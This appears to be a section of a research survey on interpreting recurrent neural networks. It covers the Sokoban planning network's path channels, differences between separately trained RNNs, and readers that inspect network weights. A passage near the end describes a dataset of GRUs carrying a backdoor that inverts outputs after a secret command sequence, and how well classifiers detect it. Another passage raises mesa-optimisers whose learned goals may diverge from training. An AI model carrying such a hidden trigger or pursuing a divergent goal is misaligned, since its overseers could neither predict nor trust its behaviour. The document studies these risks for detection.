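In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a recurrent network that plays the game well and worked out how its weights produce a route for each box. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the 432-parameter network that ARC has not managed to explain. A revised version appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026).

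### The game and the network

Each training level is a 10-by-10 grid of squares with a wall round the edge, four boxes and four targets. The network receives a picture with one pixel per square and chooses to move up, down, left or right. Training adjusted its weights only to increase a reward, without using example solutions. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. After two billion steps of practice on 900,000 levels, it solved 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels, 76.6 per cent of medium ones and 42.8 per cent of hard ones.

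Guez and colleagues introduced the design in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the network has no component built to predict what a move will do. They kept the design general to see whether training alone would produce an ability to plan.

The network is a convolutional LSTM, whose state is a stack of grids instead of a list of numbers. Each of its three layers has 32 grids, called channels, and each channel has one value for each of the board's 100 squares. The hidden state h therefore contains 3 × 32 × 100 = 9,600 numbers. When a layer updates a square, it uses the values at that square and the eight around it. The nine weights that connect one channel to another form a kernel, and the layer applies the same kernel at every square. Each layer also receives a blend of channel averages and maxima taken over the whole board, which lets some information cross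 the board quickly.

The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer. A final feedforward part, which has about 0.8 million of the weights, turns the top layer's state into a move. The layers have gates like those of other LSTMs, but the forget gate matters little. Fixing it at its average value lowered performance by only 2.7 per cent, whereas fixing the hidden state, h, at its average left the network unable to solve any level.

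### Earlier evidence from probes

The first sign of planning was that the network benefits from extra time. If experimenters show it the opening position for six extra steps before letting it move, it solves 81.3 per cent of medium levels instead of 76.6. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network also gains time by often walking the player in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step is penalised by 0.1 points. Making the network wait six steps before moving eliminated about three quarters of these early circles.

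A network could also behave this way by using extra time to compute more complicated features of the current position, without considering any future moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for information about future moves in the network's state. They trained their own network of the same design and fitted two kinds of probe to each square. One predicted whether the player would step onto the square again, and from which direction. The other predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction.

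The predictions formed routes when drawn as arrows on the board. Over the first few steps, the routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed course after running into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these predicted routes by designing levels with a short route and a long one, then adding the probes' vectors to the state to favour the long one. Interventions in the top layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

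The 2024 study tested similar probes on standard hard levels, using the network that the later work analysed. At least 90 per cent of box pushes were predictable 50 steps ahead. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent on a more lenient count, in which success with any of the other directions was enough and allowance was made for pushes that would obviously get the box stuck. For the player's movements, even the lenient figure was only 20.7 per cent.

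These results show that the state contains routes and that changing them changes behaviour. They don't explain how the weights produce the routes.

### What the 96 channels hold

To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares that a box will leave in one particular direction |
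| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the player will leave in one particular direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future movements in several directions |
| Next move, local | 4 | The next move, at the player's square |
| Next move, pooled | 4 | The next move, across the whole board |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The network represents a route as a chain of marked squares. If a box has to go right twice and then down, the box-right channels mark its first two squares and the box-down channels mark the third. Because LSTM cells have a sign symmetry, some channels mark squares with strongly negative values instead of positive ones.

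Two boxes may cross the same square at different times, so the network needs more than one channel per direction. It has short-term channels for moves in roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves up to about 50 steps away. Suppose one box will cross a square moving right and a second will later cross it moving down. The short-term box-right channel marks the square and blocks the short-term box-down channel there, while a long-term channel stores the downward move. Once the first box has passed, the blocking stops and the downward move enters the short-term channel.

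Labelled and unlabelled channels differ only by degree. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from a weighted combination of 17 features, such as the positions of the boxes and the directions of future moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined paths and 0.40 for the unlabelled channels. These figures understate how closely the channels relate to movement, because the features are yes-or-no facts and cannot capture a route that the network evaluated but did not take.

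### Testing the labels

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, should carry the plan from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with an ablation that erased only older memories. They replaced a group's values with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting from an empty state.

| Channels without older memories | Fall in solve rate (per cent) |
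|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they involve equal numbers of channels. Erasing old information from the path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing it from the other channels. But the other channels are still necessary. They include the pooled next-move channels, through which the network chooses its move, and the ablation let them go on computing anything they could from a single picture.

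A second test changed channel values according to their labels, to make the player take an action the network would not otherwise have chosen. The table compares the success rates with the lenient figures for the 2024 probes.

| What the experimenters changed | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, pooled | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels, local | 98.9 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1 |
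| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7 |

The first two rows are unsurprising, since those channels sit just before the output. The box-movement channels did about as well as the probe, with overlapping margins of error. The agent-movement result, 53.2 per cent, is weak. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and that they did not restrict the test to such moments. This is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the test with that restriction.

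### How the kernels extend a path

The labels made it possible to read the kernels between channels. In a simplified example with one row of squares, a box stands on square B and has to reach a target on square H, so a box-right channel should end up marking squares B to G.

The route starts from both ends, with one kernel marking the box's square and another marking the square just before the target. At each update, a square's total is its own value plus those of its left and right neighbours. The square behind the box and the target's square also receive −3, which stops the route from spreading into them. Each total then becomes 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

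| Update | A | B (box) | C | D | E | F | G | H (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two halves meet after two updates, whereas starting from the box alone would take five. Further updates change nothing because the stop signals cancel whatever spreads past the ends.

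The trained network has kernels for each of these jobs, though its values are continuous and it extends paths forwards and backwards with separate kernels. The kernels that start a path cover a larger area than the others, so they can detect a box or target several squares away. Stop signals come from the picture and from the object channels, and they also keep paths from running through walls. Other kernels turn a path by passing a value from, say, a box-right channel to a box-down channel. The turn kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.

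Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model because they encode where a box will be after a push. Other kernels copy the box's path to the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box to push it. These channels also have extension kernels, which find a way for the player to reach the box.

### Dead ends and competing routes

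The network can also abandon a bad path, as Taufeeque and colleagues observed on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backwards from the target came to a fork, where it could continue straight or turn. The straight kernels were stronger, so it continued, turned at the next wall and then hit another wall. The channel became strongly negative there. Because the path had grown backwards, the forward extension kernels carried this negative value back along it to the fork, where it weakened the choice to go straight. The other branch then grew until it met the path coming from the box.

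When the experimenters made the value at the wall positive, the network drew a route through the wall. They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when a path was collapsing next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the collapse in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, possibly because negative values have other uses in short-term channels.

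One of these uses is choosing between directions. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions have negative weights to one another and positive weights to themselves, so a small lead grows. Suppose two channels start at 0.55 and 0.50, and each update doubles a channel's value, subtracts the other's and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The values become 0.60 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.30, then 1 and 0. In a level with two equally good routes, the trained network soon settled on one. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

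This pattern of weights was complete after about 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the total, and then only grew stronger.

### Scaling the kernels for larger boards

If the kernels extend paths, strengthening them should extend paths further. The convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the final part of the network cannot, so the researchers replaced that part with a small probe for the next move. The network then solved the 20-by-20 level but failed on a 40-by-40 version, where path values faded after 10 to 15 squares.

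Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by a constant made the paths last longer, and the network solved the 40-by-40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a run at 1.4 in which the path became stuck in a loop. On levels consisting of a long zigzag corridor, a constant of 1.2 raised the largest size the network could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

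It is impressive that an explanation could be used both to identify a failure and to choose an edit to the weights that repaired it. But the edit scaled all the recurrent kernels together, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. The test therefore supports the idea that paths fail by fading, but it does not show that the extension kernels alone are responsible.

### Four more networks

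Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves. By this kind of count, the original network had 38 movement and next-move channels, and the new ones had between 28 and 36. All four had short-term and long-term channels, and their average extension kernels followed the same pattern. Most of the networks also showed competition between directions.

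The description is accurate for kernels averaged together. But plots of single kernels between box-down channels in the original network show the expected pattern in many cases, not most, so someone who picked one kernel at random might not recognise its purpose.

The only evidence from other network designs comes from probes. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' method to different recurrent Sokoban networks. A network with fewer layers seemed to plan less before each move and catch up over the following moves, and it solved nearly as many levels as a deeper one.

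### Why these weights could be read

Convolution removes much of the freedom that makes other recurrent weights hard to read. Training can still put the channels in any order and reverse their signs, but it cannot scatter the squares of the board across unrelated units. Each value in a channel corresponds to a particular square, to within a square or two, so an analyst can overlay the channel on the board and compare it with what happens there. For the sequence-repeating networks, by contrast, Karuvally and colleagues first had to calculate which directions held the memories.

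Convolution also leaves far fewer weights to explain. An ordinary matrix connecting all 3,200 values in one layer to one another would have 10.24 million weights, whereas kernels connecting the same 32 channels have 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216. If a kernel moves a value one square to the right, it does so at every square where it applies, so an analyst only has to work this out once.

The game also makes the network easier to analyse, because a Sokoban route consists of visible moves. Researchers can record the player's moves and check whether a channel marked them in advance.

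### What the explanation leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels leave a substantial gap in the explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them in an appendix as not very useful, but write in the main text that their values are sometimes important and seem to matter on harder levels. They suspect that these channels hold rules of thumb that favour some paths over others. For example, paths tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, and nobody has traced this tendency to particular weights.

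Researchers also cannot use the explanation to predict when the network will leave one box for another and return to it later. Moving the player one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Someone who knew all the labelled channels and kernels could therefore explain many routes after the fact but would mispredict some. The network remains far from understood under ARC's standard, which requires an analyst to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights.

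AI systems may be able to do some of the remaining work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but no web access. The agents' reports recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of the original study's 11 main findings. The agents were better at finding information with probes than at explaining how the network used it, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

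### Planning, search or optimisation

Bush and colleagues say a network plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on the result. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter test for search, requiring a network to generate several complete or partial plans and select the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had found no record of a plan's value in the network's state, and the levels where extra time helped were not those that required the most work from a standard search algorithm.

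The researchers changed their minds because of what they found in the kernels. In the 2025 paper, they treat the strength of a path as its value, because stronger paths suppress weaker ones. They also present the network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. Hubinger and colleagues coined this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. AI safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal may differ from the one used in training.

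The claim about value is the weakest part of this case. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a state with two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to fill. The network chose the longer route because extending in a straight line gave that route a stronger value at the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. Path strength therefore doesn't measure length, although the network loses points for every step in training. The network usually finds short routes because they are the first to connect.

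Later descriptions are more guarded in places. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers refer to "sort of a value function" but still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser. The conference paper's abstract describes the algorithm as "planning-like" and does not mention a value function.

Even if the Sokoban network counts as an optimiser, it is a narrow one. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a note on an earlier project at FAR AI, which also did the Sokoban work, describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. According to the note, this network is technically a learned optimiser, but its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable ones. The Sokoban network has a harder problem to solve, but the kernels identified so far are just as specialised. They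 connect boxes to targets and the player to boxes.

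## Many networks trained on the same task

Most of the explanations so far come from one or a few trained networks. The Sokoban researchers found similar average kernels in four more networks, and Lakretz and colleagues found number units again in retrained language models. But we need to know how common such agreement is before applying a reading of one network's weights to another. Networks trained on the same task can perform equally well with different internal dynamics or weights, which researchers call solution degeneracy.

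### Comparing behaviour, dynamics and weights

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this on a large scale in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 plain tanh networks on four tasks. In the flip-flop task, a network must store the latest pulse on each of several channels, like the three-bit network that Sussillo and Barak studied. In delayed discrimination, it must output which of two pulses was larger after a gap of 5 to 20 steps. The other two tasks were generating a sine wave of a requested frequency and tracking a position from a series of movements. For each task they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, with 128 units per network in the basic set-up. They stopped training soon after a network's error fell below a fixed threshold, so all the networks performed about equally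 well.

They then compared the networks in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicted how its activity changes from one step to the next. They rotated one network's rule to match another's as closely as possible and used the remaining difference as the distance between them. For weights, they reordered one network's units to bring its recurrent matrix as close as possible to another's, then took the square root of the summed squared differences.

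The table shows how four factors changed the differences between networks.

| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simple weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

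Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. In feature learning, training reshapes a network's internal responses rather than leaving the network to rely mostly on the random responses it started with. They also used penalties that pushed the recurrent matrix towards a few simple patterns or towards many zeros.

The third row holds only if feature learning stays equally strong as the network grows. Widening a network in the usual way tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike. The result therefore doesn't mean any two large networks will work the same way.

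### Why weights diverge as dynamics converge

The pattern in the first two rows makes it harder to apply a reading of one network's weights to another network. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary with the same title as the study, suggest two reasons for it. A harder task leaves fewer workable dynamics, but the sets of weights that produce them may lie further apart. Harder tasks also force more feature learning, so each network moves further from its random initial weights.

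Some of the divergence may come from the way Huang and colleagues measured it. Their weight distance allows for reordered units but not for the sign symmetry of tanh units. For example, a two-unit network might have a recurrent matrix with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Flipping the sign of one unit, along with its input and output weights, gives the rows (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.5). The two networks behave identically, but the distance between their matrices is 0.85 however the units are ordered, which is more than the norm of either matrix (0.82). The distance also doubles if every weight in both networks doubles. Huang and colleagues found that weights moved further from their starting values on harder tasks, so part of the growing distance could reflect larger weights rather than a greater variety of designs.

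The dynamical measure has a different limitation, because a drop in the average distance between networks does not show whether they all work in roughly the same way or fall into a few distinct types. Two earlier studies of this question seem to contradict each other.

### Shared fixed points

For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered four designs (plain RNN, update-gate RNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights, with 30 random starts for each combination. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, sine-wave generation and context-dependent integration, in which a network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that tells it which stream to add up.

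The researchers first measured how well a linear transformation could align the states of two networks. The networks clustered by design and activation function, but the measure was a poor guide to what they computed, because trained ReLU networks could resemble untrained ones more than they resembled trained tanh networks.

The fixed points were much more consistent. Flip-flop networks of all designs had eight stable fixed points with saddles between them, as did Sussillo and Barak's network. To compare the networks, the researchers started the state close to each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went. The resulting transition maps were very similar across designs. In the sine-wave networks, each requested frequency produced a single fixed point, around which the state oscillated at roughly that frequency. In context-dependent integration, every design stored its running total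 along an approximate line attractor, but in the linear approximations, plain RNNs needed a single lasting direction to hold the total, while gated networks spread it over many.

The comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number. The discarded networks were the most likely to work differently, so leaving them out exaggerates the agreement somewhat. But they made up less than 10 per cent of the population, too few for their removal to explain most of the agreement.

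### Different algorithms under the same settings

Two years later, in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found clearly different solutions among networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their simplest task used a tanh network with two units and no input. Its state started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at a set time. Of the 10,000 networks they trained, some settled near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and some passed it once and then faded to zero.

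A linear network that has to reach (0, 1) in two steps shows how one task can allow all three.

| Rows of the recurrent matrix | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 0) and (2, 0.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) |

Training checks only step 2, where all three networks are right. Their differences become obvious if someone lets them run for longer.

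Turner and colleagues also trained 400 plain networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three harder tasks. On delayed discrimination, some networks stored the size of the first pulse at a point where the state hardly moved. Others stored it in a loop that the state kept circling, even though the second pulse could arrive at any stage of the loop. Both kinds did well on pulse sizes and delays within the training range. With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of a looping network began to oscillate.

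In another task, the network received two pulses, "Ready" and "Set", and had to respond after Set with a delay equal to the gap between them. One network followed the same path through its state space during both intervals, so if Set came late enough, the network responded before Set arrived. Another used separate regions for the two intervals, and its state circled in the first region until Set arrived, however late that was. To sort all the networks, the researchers reduced each one to a small graph of its outputs and the changes that inputs caused. Four graphs covered 93 per cent of the 400 networks. The most common solution among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks, so the type of network also affected which solutions appeared.

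Both studies can be right because they used different tasks and different tests. Turner and colleagues point out that the 2019 tasks require a meaningful output at every step, whereas theirs require one only at the end, and suspect this is why their networks had more freedom. The two-step example supports this idea, because the first matrix in the table would be the only one possible if the state also had to be (0, 1) at step 3. Further support comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that the dynamics of delayed-discrimination networks became more alike when the networks had to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration, one of the 2019 tasks, and found differences of degree but not of kind.

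Some differences between networks appear only outside the training range, so the choice of tests matters. Maheswaranathan and colleagues mapped fixed points and the transitions between them. Turner and colleagues also gave their networks unfamiliar inputs and let them run for a long time. An analyst with a correct account of one of Turner's networks could still badly mispredict another with the same training error.

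*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed several different internal structures, although the relative independence of the units producing one of the rhythms largely persisted across runs. The paper similarly recommends checking many runs before treating a feature as part of the mechanism.

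### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Even when all the networks in a large population find the same solution, the task may allow others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, looked for them by penalising similarity between networks. They trained a reference network, then a second one with a penalty that increased with how well a linear formula could predict the reference network's activity from the second network's. They penalised a third network for resembling either of the first two. The penalty ignored activity that directly affected the output, since all networks that answer correctly must be similar there.

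The formula predicts the reference network's activity from the second network's. If it had done the reverse, the second network could have kept the usual solution, with a lot of irrelevant activity obscuring it.

All 40 ordinary networks trained on context-dependent integration used line attractors, whatever their starting weights. The penalised networks oscillated instead. Their fixed points were unstable and did not hold the running total. In the ordinary networks, each context had its own region of the state space, so a linear probe could identify which stream the network was adding up. In the first penalised network, the contexts differed in the shape of the path that the state followed, and a probe needed non-linear features to reach similar accuracy.

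The other tasks also had unusual solutions. The first penalised flip-flop network had no stable fixed point for any of its eight outputs, and its answers were slightly less clean than usual. When the task was to remember an angle, ordinary networks stored it at a fixed place on a ring of steady states. A penalised network instead stored it in a rotating pattern, so the direction that encoded the angle kept changing.

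Ordinary networks usually did better under conditions like those in training, but some penalised ones did better in difficult conditions. On the angle task, the first penalised network was clearly more accurate with heavy noise and a long memory period, and clearly less accurate when the memory period was short. These differences confirm that the oscillating solutions are not just disguised versions of the usual ones, but Qian and Pehlevan compared only two penalised networks per task with the ordinary population, which is too few to show that oscillating solutions are generally more robust. The line attractor in a network that integrates evidence is therefore partly a product of how people train networks, since the task doesn't require one.

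### Small weights or little activity

To investigate why training prefers persistent states, Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a task simple enough for mathematical analysis. A linear network receives one number and has to output it after a delay. They compared solutions by the size of their weights, the total activity they need and their sensitivity to noise.

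Two hand-built networks illustrate the trade-off. Both receive a 1 and have to output it three steps later. One has a single unit that keeps its value. The other is a chain of four units. The first unit receives the input through a weight of 0.001, each unit passes ten times its value to the next and keeps nothing, and the network outputs the fourth unit's value.

| | Persistent unit | Chain |
|---|---|---|
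| Value of the active unit, from input to output | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| Sum of squared activity up to the output | 4 | 1.01 |
| Sum of squared input and recurrent weights | 2 | 300 |
| Change in output if noise adds 0.001 at the start | 0.001 | 1 |

The chain stays almost silent until it needs to respond, but it requires large weights and amplifies noise a thousandfold.

Qian and Pehlevan found that the same trade-off holds for the best possible solutions. The recurrent matrix should have a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor, if small weights matter most. If low activity matters most, it should pass the number through many directions and amplify it on the way. They prove that the activity penalty can't fall below the delay divided by the number of units, and that a suitable chain comes within a factor of about π of this limit. They also prove that the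 activity penalty multiplied by the noise sensitivity is at least the square of the delay. With a delay of 10, for example, reducing the activity penalty from 10 to 1 raises the lower bound on sensitivity from 10 to 100.

Ordinary training tends to find solutions with small weights, which helps explain why persistent states are so common. Qian and Pehlevan found the same pattern in tanh networks trained with penalties on weights and activity. Networks pushed to keep their weights small stored the stimulus in stable fixed points. These fixed points disappeared once the activity penalty was strong enough relative to the weight penalty, and the state followed a carefully timed path instead.

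These results also cast doubt on studying only the directions in which a network's activity varies most. In the chain, the fourth unit accounts for 99 per cent of the squared activity. But when the input arrives, disturbing the fourth unit has no effect on the eventual answer, while disturbing the first changes it by a thousand times the size of the disturbance. Qian and Pehlevan saw the same mismatch between activity and influence in their low-activity networks. They then fitted networks to recordings from a brain region that mice use to prepare movements. Networks trained with noise and a moderate pressure towards low activity matched the recordings best. In networks under more of this pressure, disturbing some of the quieter directions could flip the response from left to right.

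### Couplings that a trained network can lose

The studies above compare networks from separate training runs. Dräger instead asked how much a trained network's recurrent matrix could change without affecting performance. The 72-unit network described earlier, which repeated a sequence, lost no accuracy when Dräger removed the couplings among its weaker directions.

This was a small change. Dräger classed a direction as dominant if its eigenvalue was at least 90 per cent as large as the largest one, and 64 of the 72 directions qualified. The network also had to store 64 values, because each sequence contained eight vectors of eight numbers. In the rotated basis, couplings run only one way between any two directions, so the eight weaker directions can have at most 28 couplings among them, out of 2,556 in the whole matrix. Removing the couplings among the 64 dominant directions lowered accuracy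 from 1.00 to 0.88.

Dräger also built a second network that repeated sequences, constructing its recurrent matrix in a special way that left hardly any of these couplings. The same removals therefore made no difference. This shows that a network can solve the task with or without the couplings. But the two networks were constructed differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much the solution varies between networks trained in exactly the same way.

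Dräger also trained three 64-unit networks on each of three other tasks. The table gives their average error and how much it rose after each removal. A network that always gave the average answer would have an error of 1.

| Task | Error of intact network | Rise without couplings from weaker to dominant directions | Rise without couplings among weaker directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
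| Sine waves | 0.004 | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

The couplings that the sequence network could do without were essential for sine waves and integration. Dräger suggests that in the integration networks they support the slowly growing total. Removing the couplings among the dominant directions damaged the sequence network but had little effect on the flip-flop and sine-wave networks. "Weaker" therefore refers only to eigenvalues, and an analyst can't use it to decide which weights to ignore. The couplings that matter vary between tasks, possibly because different tasks send the network's activity through different directions.

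### Recognising the training data from the weights

A person might struggle to see any trace of the training data in a network's weights, because weights vary so much between networks. Schuessler and colleagues also found that random starting values made up most of a trained network's weight matrix. But a computer can compare thousands of networks and look for statistical differences in their weights.

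*MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) introduced a collection of networks trained on the computers of more than 2,200 volunteers. The first of its three sets has 41,000 GRUs with 4,364 weights each, and each GRU imitates one of five simple machines that turn input commands into output signals. The second has another 41,000 GRUs, which imitate the same machines with a backdoor that inverts the next three outputs after a secret sequence of three commands. The third has 100,000 LSTMs with 136,846 weights each, which imitate 100 randomly generated automata.

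Clemens turned each network's weights into one long list and trained standard classifiers to identify the machine or automaton that the network had learned to imitate. With five machines to choose from, the classifiers were right for 87 to 100 per cent of the networks in the first set. With 100 automata, the best classifier was right 46 per cent of the time and a decision tree 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing.

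The backdoor was harder to detect. Clemens trained classifiers on 800 normal and 800 backdoored networks for each machine. The best classifiers were 99 or 100 per cent accurate for three of the machines, but only 71 per cent for a fourth and 55 per cent for the fifth, where guessing would give 50. Detection would be much harder for someone checking a suspicious network, because they would not normally have hundreds of examples with the same backdoor.

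The training data clearly affects the weights, but it is less clear what the classifiers detected. If all the networks started from the same random initial weights, unit 5 might have a similar role in many of them, which would make the task much easier to recognise than with independent starts. A machine with a backdoor may also take longer to learn, and longer training could change the overall size of the weights. A classifier could use such clues without detecting anything about the secret sequence. It also chooses from a list of known tasks, so it identifies the source of the training data but doesn't reconstruct the data.

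### Questioning a network instead of reading its weights

A learned reader must handle the same symmetries as a human one, such as the arbitrary order of the units. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) compares readers that work directly from the weights with readers that only feed chosen inputs to the network and observe its outputs.

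They built two collections of 1,000 LSTMs, each with two layers of 32 units, and saved every network at nine points in its training. The networks in one collection learned formal languages in which a string contains a run of a's, then b's, c's and d's. Each language fixes how many more or fewer b's, c's and d's there are than a's, and there are 216 possible languages. One of them, for example, contains "abbddd" and "aabbbcdddd". The networks in the other collection learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the images rotated by a different angle for each network.

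Each reader had to summarise a network in 16 numbers. An LSTM called the emulator then had to imitate the original network from this summary. Herrmann and colleagues trained the reader and emulator together, which rewarded the reader for including whatever the emulator needed. The table gives the emulator's error on networks it had not seen in training.

| How the reader works | Formal languages | Rotated digits |
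|---|---|---|
| Averages and spreads of the weights in each layer | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| All the weights in one list | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| A transformer that reads the weights unit by unit | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| A network designed to ignore the order of units | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed questions | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Questions that depend on earlier answers | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Both readers that tested the networks with inputs beat every reader that used the weights. The design that ignores the order of units did no better than a reader given the weights as a plain list and trained on shuffled units to learn that order doesn't matter. The order-ignoring design does not handle the sign symmetry of LSTM cells, so identical networks could still look different to it.

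Adaptive questions seemed to help with the languages, although the margins of error for the two questioning readers overlapped slightly. Only the adaptive reader's summaries let the emulator produce correct strings about as often as the original networks did. Herrmann and colleagues prove that adaptive questioning can be exponentially more efficient for some sets of functions. Suppose each of 1,024 networks has its own threshold, a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and outputs "yes" for any input at or above it. A questioner who halves the range each time can identify a network with 10 questions. If the questions are fixed in advance, the questioner needs 1,023, because two networks with neighbouring thresholds differ in their output for only one input.

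The emulation test favours readers that use a network's outputs, because those outputs show the behaviour that the emulator must copy. Herrmann and colleagues therefore also used the summaries to predict other facts about each network. The output-based readers were again the best at identifying the network's task, which was either a language or an angle of rotation. But the reader that uses the weights, regardless of the order of units, was the most consistent at predicting the digit networks' accuracy, their stage of training and the gap between their performance on familiar and new images.

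These results suggest that giving a small network inputs and observing its outputs is a better way to find out what it was trained to do than feeding its weights to another network. They don't help much with finding out how the network does it. A reader that relies on outputs can't distinguish two networks that give the same outputs for every input, even if they use different algorithms. A reader that uses weights could in principle distinguish them, but its 16 numbers would still need to be explained.

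## Mamba and other recent recurrent language models

Radford and colleagues' model of product reviews, the largest network described so far in this report, has about 80 million weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a language model that also carries a recurrent state through the text. It has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

Recurrence returned to large language models because attention, the operation by which a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, takes a lot of memory and computation on long texts. A transformer that generates text has to store vectors for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, and its total computation grows with the square of the length. A recurrent layer has a state of fixed size and does the same amount of work for each token, so its total computation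 grows only linearly. In the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each recurrent layer has 64 parallel parts, and the state of each part is a grid of 64 by 128 numbers. The layer's state therefore holds 524,288 numbers, however long the text is.

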